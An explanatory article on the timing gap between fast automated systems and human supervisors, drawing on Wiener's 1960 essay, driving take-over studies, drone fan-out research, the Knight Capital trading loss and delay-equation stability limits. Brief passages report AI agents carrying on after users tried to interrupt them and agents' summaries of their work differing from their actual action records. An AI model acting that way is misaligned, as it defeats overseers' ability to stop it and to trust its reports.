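# Tempo mismatch between fast AI action loops and slow human supervision

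## Two control loops running at different speeds

Automated systems often act faster than the people responsible for them can follow. A trading program can place and cancel many orders in the time a person needs to read one line on a screen. An AI agent, a program that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf, can issue dozens of commands before its user checks on it. A person may have full formal authority to stop such a system and still be unable to do so before the damage happens. Tempo mismatch is a large difference between the time an automated system needs for one cycle of action and the time a person needs to observe, judge and correct it. It occurs in financial markets, warfare, cyber defence and the supervision of AI agents, though it does not always cause harm.

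### Feedback, action and supervision

A feedback loop is a cycle in which a person or device acts, senses the result and uses it to choose the next action. A driver trying to hold 100 kilometres an hour uses one. When the speedometer shows 95, the driver presses the pedal a little, looks again and eases off. A cycle of a second or two is fast enough, because the car's speed barely changes between glances.

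Suppose the driver switches on adaptive cruise control, which measures the distance to the car ahead and brakes or accelerates to keep that distance steady. Two loops now run in the same car. The cruise control runs the action loop, sensing, choosing and acting many times a second. The driver runs the supervisory loop, watching the cruise control, judging whether its behaviour makes sense and overriding it if not.

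The supervisory delay is the time from the first sign of trouble until the driver's correction takes effect. In that time the driver has to look up, realise that the traffic ahead has stopped and that the cruise control is not braking, and move a foot to the pedal. If this takes two and a half seconds, a car going 100 kilometres an hour travels about 70 metres before it starts to brake, and then needs roughly 50 more to stop. The intervention window is the time during which braking can still prevent the crash. If the stationary traffic is 200 metres away when trouble first shows, the window is a little over five seconds and the driver uses about half of it. If the traffic is 100 metres away, the window is a little under two seconds, so the driver brakes too late even after making the correct decision.

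The cruise control, the driver and the tempo mismatch are the same in both cases. The outcome depends on whether the supervisory delay fits inside the intervention window. Control engineers have formulas for how much delay a loop can tolerate, but this comparison is enough to explain why a very fast machine can be harmless. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, give the example of a car's fuel injection, which runs too quickly for any human to oversee as it happens. Engineers control it by defining its limits beforehand and building them into the device, and people still regard drivers as in control of their cars.

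Military writers often describe an action cycle using the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), developed by the US Air Force officer and strategist John Boyd. Boyd is best known for claiming that the side with the faster cycle gains the advantage. For supervision, the orient step, which means working out what the observations mean, deserves more attention than it usually gets. Manheim and Homewood note that Boyd's original version put almost all of the complexity there. Schemes that rank machines by "level of autonomy" tend to omit this step and focus on who decides and who acts. Similarly, a stop button lets a supervisor act quickly but doesn't help them work out what is going on.

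### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), described the problem of mismatched speeds in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a 1960 essay in *Science*. He argued against the belief that because people make machines, they can interfere with a machine and change its policy at any time.

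Wiener conceded to his opponents that people might eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they could build. But there was no guarantee that they would understand it in less time than the machine took to operate, or even within any particular number of years. Machines already worked far faster than people on a limited range of tasks, so even without superhuman intelligence, a machine could finish its task long before anyone understood how it had done it.

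If people are late to understand what a machine is doing, their criticism also comes late, and they may correctly identify a fault only after the harm is done. Wiener argued that preventing disaster requires human understanding to develop in step with the machine's performance. He gave the example of a driver whose car may already have hit a wall by the time they react to what their senses report and try to stop.

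The third step concerns people who can stop the machine. "Human action is a feedback action," Wiener wrote, and a switch is of little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to press it. He compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move, with locomotor ataxia. An ataxic patient may have sound muscles and motor nerves, but cannot stand up either because they cannot reliably sense where their limbs are. Wiener's warning that "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off" puts a supervisor with a working off switch but no timely information about the machine in the ataxic patient's position.

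One of Wiener's examples is the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a broom carrying water and would drown if he had to search his master's library for the spell to stop it. Another is a factory programmed for maximum output of bottles, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow enough for a person to count the bottles, but the owner's information about sales moves even more slowly. The same problem can therefore arise over seconds or months, and a quicker sales report would have fixed it in the factory without any change to the machinery.

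Wiener therefore concluded that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people lack the data to intervene before it finishes, they had better be quite sure, before starting it, that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

He closed with the broader claim that this trouble arises whenever two controllers act together on very different time scales, whichever is faster. His example of the human being faster was the individual scientist within the development of science, where fifty years count as a day. The scientist must judge from a short stretch of this long process whether it serves the ends he or she cares about. Because the problem lies in the mismatch, it could also occur with a slow machine under an impatient supervisor.

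The essay was written at a time when people had reason to think about irrevocable actions. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how the move from bombers to intercontinental missiles changed a president's position. Bombers took two or three hours to reach the point of no return. With missiles, the president had to decide within a few minutes, and nobody could recall a missile after launch. The change of delivery vehicle closed that window for intervention without any thinking machine.

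Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's learning checkers program, replied in *Science* a few months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, arguing that it has no will and that any intentions it seems to show are its programmer's, either specified in advance or derived from what the programmer specified (quoted in Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes*). This is a strong answer to fears of rebellious machines, but it doesn't address the argument about timing. The bottle factory has no will of its own and bankrupts its owner by following its instructions exactly. If anything, Samuel's phrase about intentions specified in advance supports Wiener's point, since it places the human contribution before the action starts.

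Samuel's later comment is a stronger objection to Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (1981) he called Wiener's preoccupation with the dangers of automation almost paranoid and judged the fears "largely unjustified", given how much good computers had done. Two decades of fast and mostly beneficial computers are evidence that speed alone is not enough to cause disaster, but they are weaker evidence about machines that can do something irreversible at that speed.

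### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Lawyers, officers and engineers commonly describe a person's role by its position relative to "the loop". In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) quotes Human Rights Watch's 2012 definitions for weapons, which generalise easily to other systems. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person commands or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without any human input or interaction.

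When a person is in the loop, every action waits for approval, which slows the machine to human speed. This preserves control but loses much of the benefit of a fast machine. A person on the loop does not slow the machine, but control then depends entirely on whether the supervisory delay is shorter than the intervention window. With nobody in or on the loop, any control must come from limits that people set beforehand. The pressure is usually to move away from requiring approval. At a US Senate hearing in February 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, argued for moving some systems from "in" to "on" the loop so that decisions could happen "at the speed of relevance", with people reserved for the decisions that ethically require them.

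A serious weakness of this vocabulary is that whether someone is in, on or out of the loop depends on which loop one means. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also uses adaptive cruise control as an example. If the process is driving the car, including choosing when to switch the system on and off, the driver is in the loop. If the process is keeping speed and distance, the same driver is on the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives a military example in which a pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and releases a missile, which then finds and intercepts the target with its own radar. The pilot is in the loop for the launch and out of the loop for the guidance.

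DiNapoli also objects that the phrase "human in the loop" sets no standard for the quality of the human's involvement. A person who approves each action without time to assess it meets the definition as well as one who studies every case. He concludes that the US Department of Defense should drop the vocabulary and require "meaningful human control" instead. He may well be right about policy, but the three terms are still useful for comparing speeds if whoever uses them states which action the person approves or watches and how much time that person has.

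### Layers of control and the time to think

The cruise control example had two loops, but people driving an ordinary car run several at once. *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control* (Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, 2003) describes four nested layers. Tracking, the lowest, consists of the small corrections that hold speed and lane position, each of which typically takes under a second and needs almost no attention. Regulating includes choosing a target speed or a position relative to other traffic, and takes from one second to a minute. Monitoring follows the traffic, the hazards and the state of the car over ten minutes or the whole trip. Targeting, the choice of destination and of how to drive, takes some minutes, mostly before departure. Higher layers set goals for lower ones and receive feedback from them. Disturbances also travel upwards. When an active safety system suddenly intervenes in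 tracking, it can disrupt the driver's regulating, and a large enough disturbance reaches monitoring too.

Different speeds are therefore a normal part of control. Someone who picks a destination doesn't need to approve each movement of the wheel. Hollnagel and colleagues call a driver and car together "in control" if no unexpected conditions arise, or if the pair can avoid unwanted outcomes when such conditions do arise. By that standard, a supervisor can ignore nearly every cycle of a fast machine and remain in control, as long as the slower layers can still catch the fast one's errors.

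Erik Hollnagel, the safety researcher behind this model, had earlier proposed an account of what happens to people when time runs short. It compares the time available with two other quantities, the time a person needs to evaluate the situation and the time needed to select an action. Imagine an operator who needs twenty seconds for the first and ten for the second. With five minutes in hand the operator can look ahead and weigh alternatives. With thirty-five seconds there is room for one assessment and one choice. With ten seconds the operator has to act before the assessment is finished. Hollnagel distinguished four modes of control along this range, which Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues, in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events* (2026), summarise in roughly these terms:

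| Mode | Time, as the person perceives it | Evaluation of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Abundant | Elaborate | Models and predictions |
| Tactical | Adequate | Detailed | Plans and experience |
| Opportunistic | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit and association |
| Scrambled | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |

The modes can be self-reinforcing. A wrong action in a scramble leaves even less time for the next choice, while a right one brings the goal closer and gives the person time to think again. Competence, organisational support and the design of the display also affect how much a person can do with the time available.

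In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues ran what they considered the first independent test of the four modes. They asked 24 teams of four people to balance supply and demand in a simulated gas network for about an hour. Consumption could change at any moment, and the operators' information about it was always slightly out of date. Some teams shared a room and others worked apart, connected by video and telephone; the displays also varied. A researcher watched the recordings and assigned each minute to one of the modes. A second researcher coded three of the tapes, and the results agreed well with the first researcher's (a rank correlation of 0.79).

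Hollnagel's account predicts that people move through the modes step by step, and only five of the 280 transitions skipped a mode. Teams also recovered, moving from scrambled to opportunistic control 45 times and from opportunistic to tactical control 77 times. Both groups that shared a room spent more time in tactical control than the separated teams with the abstract display, and less time in scrambled control than the separated teams with the realistic display.

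This supports the modes as a description of behaviour, but it is weaker support for the claim about time, because Stanton and colleagues varied location and display, not time pressure. The orderly sequence is also a little less impressive than it looks, because if behaviour changes gradually and coders rate it on a four-point scale every minute, most changes will be to a neighbouring point. Three quarters of the participants were students, with an hour's training.

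In newer work, Woltjer and colleagues studied airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The crews had to abandon a landing, lost the autopilot's heading control and then flew into birds that stopped one engine and damaged two others. For nine crews, the researchers compared control modes with the share of desirable actions that industry experts saw each crew carry out. Higher modes generally went with higher scores. One crew deliberately gave itself plenty of time on the second approach, worked strategically and scored 75 per cent. Another ran out of time because it turned towards the runway early, and scored 13 per cent in a largely scrambled approach.

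The study covered only nine crews, and the researchers ran no statistical test. They also used perceived time as one criterion for assigning the modes, so the study cannot show that a shortage of time caused the poorer mode. Its most useful observation is that the better crews often *created* time, which a pilot can do by delaying the approach. A person supervising a fast automated system can do this only if they can slow or pause the system while its state is still worth saving.

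### Two ways that control can decay

If people cannot keep up with an action loop, two kinds of human involvement are still easy to arrange, and both can look like control to an outsider. Each needs a definition strict enough that evidence can count against it.

In retrospective review, people examine actions after they have taken effect. Manheim and Homewood distinguish control, which people exercise before or during an action, from oversight, which often comes afterwards, but they do not dismiss oversight. A bank that discovers a fraudulent payment in time can reverse it, so the window for intervention can remain open after a payment has gone through. Where reversal is impossible, review can still discourage carelessness, prevent a repetition and warn other firms. A record showing that the responsible people regularly first assess actions when it is too late to prevent harm would be evidence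 that human control has decayed into retrospective review. Regular corrections before that point, or successful reversals, would be evidence against it.

Opportunistic intervention is a correction that a person makes because something happened to stand out, without a plan or a full understanding of the situation. The term is borrowed from Hollnagel's third mode, in which, as Stanton and colleagues describe it, the operator reacts to alarms, lights and noise and falls back on habit. If people stop the loud or familiar problem but miss equally dangerous quiet ones, or catch a problem only because somebody happened to look at the right screen, the intervention was opportunistic, even if it turned out well. The term doesn't apply when people catch dangerous cases consistently, using a procedure they settled beforehand and knowing the system's state. The label needs some care, because operators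 facing a strange fault sometimes deliberately try an action to see what it reveals, and Hollnagel's scheme treats such exploration as a variety of the opportunistic mode.

When an automated system acts many times before the people responsible for it can respond, do their corrections still arrive inside the intervention window? Or is human control reduced to reviewing events afterwards and stepping in by chance? These last two can occur together, as when a chance observation leads to one hurried correction and a long inquiry afterwards. Which designs prevent this loss of control?

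## What a person must do to stop a fast system

The supervisory delay has five steps: noticing that something is wrong, understanding what it is, deciding what to do, reaching the control and waiting for it to work. Someone supervising a trading program or an AI agent goes through the same steps as a driver braking for stationary traffic, though the share of time each step takes differs a lot. Each step has its own causes of delay, so a remedy for one may do nothing for the rest.

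### Five steps from trouble to correction

Noticing trouble takes longer when the signs are faint, rare or somewhere nobody is looking. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person collects cues until they have enough evidence to step in. Poorly designed interfaces and cues that appear too briefly slow this down. A fast machine makes brief cues more likely, since its warnings can scroll off a screen within a second.

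Understanding means working out what the cue indicates. Experience, prior beliefs and the perceived downside of stepping in unnecessarily all affect it, and people can get it wrong without realising. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a defect that caused no obvious failure. Participants who missed these silent defects were often highly confident. Some made only generic checks, and some misread evidence of the defect in front of them. The supervisory delay had no end in these cases because the participants believed they had finished checking.

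Deciding to stop a system is slow when stopping it is expensive, when nobody knows who has the authority, or when people have to work out on the spot what would justify it. Reaching the control may mean moving a hand, or logging in to a server and finding the colleague with permission to shut the system down.

The last step, waiting for the control to work, depends mostly on the machine. A car takes time to stop even after the driver presses the brake. Software can stop almost instantly, but it doesn't always. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of incidents with AI agents, includes cases in which an agent carried on after its user tried to interrupt it, and others in which the agent finished something consequential before anyone could reasonably have reacted. The researchers selected incidents in which recovery had failed, so their collection doesn't show how often either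 happens in ordinary use.

People often go through the steps more than once. If they misunderstand the problem, they decide on the wrong remedy, carry it out, wait, and then have to notice that it hasn't worked.

### How quickly drivers take back control

Researchers have measured these delays most thoroughly in cars that drive themselves part of the time. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator that steers and brakes by itself. Then an alert sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers record how long the participant takes to brake, steer or press a button. This take-over time covers everything from noticing to reaching the control, but not the time the car takes to respond.

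Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 129 such experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of the average take-over times from 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds.

The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the quickest conditions, people only had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign. In the slowest, they had a 60-second countdown and used about a third of it. Much of this spread therefore reflects how much time people had rather than how fast they could move. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found the same pattern at shorter times. Drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they take over.

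Comparisons within a single experiment give a better idea of what lengthens each step, because everything else stays the same:

| Comparison | Average change in take-over time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone, against not holding one | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand, against staying alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic nearby, against an empty road | 0.49 s longer |
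| Audible alert, against a visual alert only | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second take-over, against the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Any take-over alert, against none | 0.58 s shorter |

The rows on closed eyes, traffic and audible alerts are each based on five or fewer studies. Alerts mainly help people notice. Traffic gives them more to understand and decide about, and holding a phone makes them slower to reach the wheel. In another experiment by some of the same researchers, drivers took longer to move their arms from what they were doing to the wheel than to perceive and process the alert.

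Drivers can take back the controls before they understand what is happening on the road or how best to respond. One review of eleven studies judged that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds of warning to take over successfully, and another, of seventeen studies, judged 10 seconds adequate. These warnings are roughly two and a half to four times as long as the average take-over time. Part of the difference is the time it takes to steer round an obstacle, so not all of it is time spent understanding the situation. But Zhang and colleagues also cite several experiments in which drivers under mental strain or short of time responded quickly but dangerously, braking or steering violently.

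The average of 2.72 seconds is probably too low as a guide to real emergencies, because nearly all the experiments used simulators and the averages exclude participants who never reacted. Collisions also depend on the slowest drivers, such as one who has fallen asleep, and reaction times varied much more in conditions with longer averages (a correlation of 0.82). For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues decline to propose a safe warning time.

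Drivers are close to a best case for human supervision. They are watching one machine, the pedals are within reach, they usually have years of practice, and braking is often the right thing to do. Participants in a simulator also have good reason to expect something to go wrong within the hour.

### Losing vigilance and losing the picture

Most real supervisors wait much longer for something that may never happen. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed signals late in a watch, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth built a test. Participants watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and had to report the occasional double step. After half an hour they detected about 10 per cent fewer of these, and their performance declined more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session. A half-hour break after the first half hour restored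 their performance.

People get worse at noticing signals the longer they watch for them, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving, summarises research that found most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. The decline is worse when signals are rare and the task demands little, and a reliable machine creates both conditions for its supervisor. Removing most of a machine's faults therefore makes it safer, but probably makes the supervisor worse at catching the faults that remain.

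A drop of 10 per cent is fairly modest. Mackworth's participants also knew exactly what to look for and could report it without understanding anything else about the clock. Supervisors of complex machines also face what researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. A person who has stopped doing a task gradually loses track of its current state, and so performs worse when they have to take over again.

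*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports an experiment in which thirty people worked on a simulated control task, with the work divided between person and computer in different ways. The automation failed several times. People performed best in normal operation when the computer carried out the actions, but they recovered less well from failures if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Choosing the arrangement that performs best in normal operation would therefore make it harder for people to recover from a failure.

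Cummings and Mitchell (2008) measured how long operators took to help drones in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences. The drones flew themselves, but unexpected events forced the operator to change the plan seven times in one half-hour session and thirteen times in the other. Once an operator turned to a drone that needed help, it took 81.5 seconds on average to work out a solution and send it. Before that, the drone waited an average of 35.0 seconds if the operator was busy with another drone, and 263.7 seconds if the operator had not realised that it needed help.

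These unnoticed problems accounted for 63 per cent of all the waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the software counted operators as unaware if a drone needed attention and they were doing nothing, even though they might have been thinking. The delays also varied widely, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average. Because the simulation compressed missions of several hours into thirty minutes, the relative lengths of the delays matter more than their lengths in seconds. Operators took about three times as long to notice a problem as to solve it, even though they had trained for up to two hours and were competing for a prize.

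### One person, several machines

The drone operators also had to divide their attention, which creates a delay of its own. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a simple measure of how many machines one person can handle, which they called fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to put it right (Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time). The formula is:

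fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time

Suppose a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of a person's attention. Each 75-second cycle takes 15 seconds of the person's time, so one person can in theory run five such robots. If the robots work four times as fast and get into trouble after 15 seconds, but each still needs 15 seconds of help, the number one person can run, called fan-out, falls to two. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, the time it can work alone, but it also gets work done more slowly.

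Olsen and Wood tested the effect of speed in *Fan-out*. University students competed for cash prizes by guiding simulated robots through a maze to find targets. They had more robots than they could use, and the researchers counted how many were moving at any moment. The simplest robot went straight ahead until it hit an obstacle, then stopped. At the lowest of three speeds, people kept an average of 2.54 of these robots moving. The average fell to 1.21 at double the speed and 0.89 at triple, so people could not keep even one robot moving all the time. With a somewhat more capable robot, which bounced off obstacles, people kept more moving at every speed, but the average still fell from 4.44 at the lowest speed to 1.62 at five times that speed.

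More capable machines can make up for some of this. In another of the races, a robot that planned its way round nearby obstacles had a fan-out of 5.11, against 1.46 for the simplest kind. Its fan-out reached 9.09 in a maze with fewer obstacles. When the maze no longer fitted on the screen and people had to scroll, the effort of each interaction rose by 25 to 46 per cent. These robots never crashed, though, and one that hit an obstacle waited harmlessly for help, whereas a trading program or an AI agent may well keep acting after something goes wrong.

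The formula also assumes that the person turns to each robot the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding waiting time, both in the queue and before the operator notices, to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the earlier example waits 15 seconds for attention, the predicted fan-out drops from five to three. With the waits from the busier drone session, predicted capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest drop was for the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. This automation removed most of the routine work, but operators still overlooked drones that needed them.

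Operators had particular trouble with a version that gave more on-screen advice. It highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes. Operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones already in the air. Only three people used each version, so this result is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to assume that more information always shortens the delay.

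Both formulas assume that the machines run into trouble independently, at scattered moments, but machines that share a fault can all go wrong together. If all four drones had needed help at once, and each had taken 81.5 seconds, the last would have waited about four minutes even if the operator had noticed every problem immediately.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled around a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. A software error on the morning of 1 August 2012 cost it more than $460 million. The main facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

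The error was in an automated router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new software on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so seven servers handled the new orders correctly while the eighth ran Power Peg. The function had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. Knight had moved that counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so Power Peg now kept trading after the order was filled.

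The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second, but Knight realised it on the positions it had built up, so nobody watching that morning could have seen it mount at a steady rate. The losses pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

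The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., 89 minutes before the market opened and before the fault had produced any unwanted trades. Knight's systems began sending automatic emails that named the router and identified the faulty function in the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the 9:30 open. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

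Soon after the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one of the firm's accounts and realized that something was wrong. Their monitoring display did little to help them judge how serious it was. It raised no automatic alarm and did not show each account's limit, so viewers had to remember it. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its figures that morning were inaccurate.

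Understanding the problem took longer because the account collected positions from several sources, and staff could not quickly tell where these had come from. The emails would have pointed them to Power Peg, but nobody used the emails in the diagnosis.

Knight also had no procedure for such an incident, and its technicians had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. They tried to find and repair the fault while the router kept trading, which made the delay much longer than necessary. A repair required a correct diagnosis, but to disconnect the router people only needed to know that it was doing something badly wrong, which they knew soon after the opening. The staff did have a reason to hesitate, because the router handled at least one per cent of US share trading and disconnecting it would have disrupted many customers.

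Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made things worse, because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC does not say why the staff removed the software. They may have focused on the new release simply because it stood out, since undoing the most recent change is a common and often correct first response to a software fault. If so, this was opportunistic intervention as defined earlier. The staff could act on all eight servers but, like Wiener's ataxic patient, lacked the information to do so usefully.

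The order does not show how much of the 45 minutes each step took. The last step, stopping the router, ended the unwanted trading, but Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions.

### What displays and training can shorten

Better displays would have helped Knight most before the market opened. The SEC concluded that including the emails in the firm's monitoring, or having a second person check the installation, could have prevented the event. One person with a spare hour to read the emails would have been enough. After the opening, a display that showed each account's limit beside its current position, and where that position came from, would have helped staff notice and understand the problem sooner.

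If every minor error raises an alarm, staff will learn to ignore alarms, just as people who approve an AI agent's actions all day come to approve them without much thought. A supervisor who reads only an agent's summary may quickly become confident about something that didn't happen. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends checking the agent's account of its work against the raw record of its actions, because the two can differ.

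Training can speed up several steps at once. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing drivers may achieve more than designing new kinds of alert. Knight would probably have benefited most from training for the decision, by rehearsing a rule to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also proposes teaching people which errors to expect and rotating them between tasks to prevent fatigue. The rotation fits Mackworth's finding about breaks. The paper suggests treating shorter reviews with an unchanged approval rate as a sign that attention is slipping.

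Training helps much less in understanding a fault that nobody has seen before. Firms tend to prepare for the last incident. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after it left test data in a live trading system. It changed that system to prevent a repeat, but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders. This retrospective review did some good, but it left the router unchanged.

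If better displays and a rehearsed shutdown had cut the 45 minutes to five, Knight would have lost about $51 million at the average rate. The actual figure might have been quite different, since the loss did not necessarily grow evenly, but Knight would very likely have lost far less than it did.

Even so, people could not have enforced Knight's own $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion after 45 minutes, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second, so at that pace the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. An alert driver with a foot near the brake usually takes longer than that to respond to an alarm. Only an automatic connection between the limit and the router could have held the account to $2 million. Knight had no such connection, although an SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic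 limits on their trading. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which was the first under that rule, according to the SEC (2013).

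## How much control survives a delay

Most automated systems leave people more time than Knight's router did. A few simple calculations roughly estimate how much damage a given delay allows and show why shortening the delay helps far more in some cases than in others.

### Steady harm and doubling harm

A system that takes r actions per second will take r × T actions during a supervisory delay of T seconds, if it keeps acting at the same rate until the correction takes effect. For example, an AI agent that acts once every 2 seconds takes 45 actions in the 90 seconds its supervisor needs to stop it.

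Those 45 actions may all be harmless, but if each one orders the wrong part and costs $10 to correct, the loss after 90 seconds is $450. The loss is proportional to both the delay and the agent's speed.

Some kinds of harm grow faster as they get larger, as when a computer worm spreads from every machine it infects. If the harm starts at H₀ and doubles every d seconds, it grows to H₀ × 2^(T/d) after a delay of T seconds. The table compares the wrong orders with a loss that starts at $10 and doubles every 90 seconds.

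| Delay | Steady loss | Doubling loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | $450 | $20 |
| 5 minutes | $1,500 | About $100 |
| 15 minutes | $4,500 | About $10,000 |
| 30 minutes | $9,000 | About $10 million |

The doubling loss is much smaller than the steady loss for the first few minutes and overtakes it only after about 13 minutes. A supervisor who judged urgency by the damage so far would attend to the steady loss first, even though the doubling loss is more urgent. Cutting the delay from 30 minutes to 15 halves the steady loss but divides the doubling loss by 1,024. If the machine ran twice as fast, so that the doubling loss doubled every 45 seconds, a 15-minute delay would cost about $10 million instead of $10,000.

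No real harm doubles for ever. A worm eventually runs out of vulnerable computers, so the formula exaggerates the damage from long delays.

### Why a late correction can make things worse

In these examples the supervisor stops the machine. Often a supervisor adjusts it instead, looks at the result and adjusts it again. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *Places to Intervene in a System*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows illustrates the effect of delay on this process with a shower she once used in an old London hotel. The water took at least a minute to respond to the taps, so its temperature swung from hot to cold and back to hot.

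The simplest equation for this situation is:

x'(t) = −k·x(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the error at time t, meaning how far the system is from where it should be, and x'(t) is how quickly the error is changing. The supervisor responds after a delay of τ (tau), to the error as it was τ minutes ago. The strength of the correction, k, is the fraction of that observed error the supervisor removes each minute. The equation assumes that the error doesn't grow by itself and that the supervisor doesn't account for corrections already under way.

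University of Pittsburgh's *Delay equations in biology* derives the limit of stability for a population whose members start using resources only at a certain age. Substituting x(t) = e^(λt) turns the equation into λ = −k·e^(−λτ). Errors die away if every solution λ has a negative real part. At the limit of stability, λ is an imaginary number iω, and the error oscillates forever at the same size. Substituting iω for λ gives cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = k·sin(ωτ). The first solution is ωτ = π/2, so kτ is also π/2. The system is therefore stable only if kτ is below π/2, or about 1.57.

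With a 10-minute delay, k must stay below about 0.157 per minute. If the supervisor removes more than about 16 per cent of the observed error each minute, the swings grow. The next table shows three supervisors with this delay, each starting from an error that has been at 100 for some time.

| Correction strength k | First swing past the target | Swing back | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
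| 0.03 per minute | None | None | Error falls below 10 after about 51 minutes |
| 0.1 per minute | −50 | +24 | Swings shrink, but the next still reaches −11 |
| 0.3 per minute | −250 | +556 | Swings keep growing |

The most forceful supervisor sees a reading of 100 throughout the first ten minutes and removes 30 each minute. By the time the readings begin to fall, the true error is −200. The readings are accurate and the supervisor responds to them in the right direction, but they are out of date. The gentlest supervisor is also the first to bring the error within 10 of zero and keep it there, because it has no overshoots to correct.

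Flach, Carroll and colleagues (2015) draw the same lesson for organisations in *Striving for safety*. When actions take a long time to have an effect, only a narrow range of responses is stable, so actions should be small and tentative. The opposite mistake is called pilot-induced oscillation in aviation, where a pilot's over-corrections make the aircraft unstable. Flach and colleagues offer control theory as a guide to intuition and doubt that anyone could build an accurate mathematical model of a whole organisation. The figure of 0.157 deserves the same caution when the supervisor is a person, because a person may well notice the swings and ease off.

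Gentle correction isn't always safe either. If the error grows by itself at a rate g, the equation becomes:

x'(t) = g·x(t) − k·x(t−τ)

The correction now has to be strong enough to overcome the growth but weak enough not to cause swings. A theorem by Hayes, also given in the Pittsburgh notes, implies that k can do both only if gτ is less than 1, which means the delay must be shorter than about 1.44 times the doubling time d. With a 10-minute delay and an error that doubles every 10 minutes, k has to lie between about 0.069 and 0.116 per minute. With the same delay, no k works if the error doubles every 6.9 minutes or faster.

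This limit applies only to corrections made in proportion to the last reading. It doesn't apply to shutting the process down, because a shutdown doesn't depend on a series of up-to-date readings. A supervisor who can predict how the process will develop may also do better. The limit is still a good reason to give the supervisor of a fast-growing problem a way to stop it as well as adjust it.

### When requests arrive faster than anyone can review them

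Requiring approval for every action prevents harm from building up during the delay, but it creates a queue. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the basic constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items that arrive in a period, L is the time each review takes and C is the time reviewers have.

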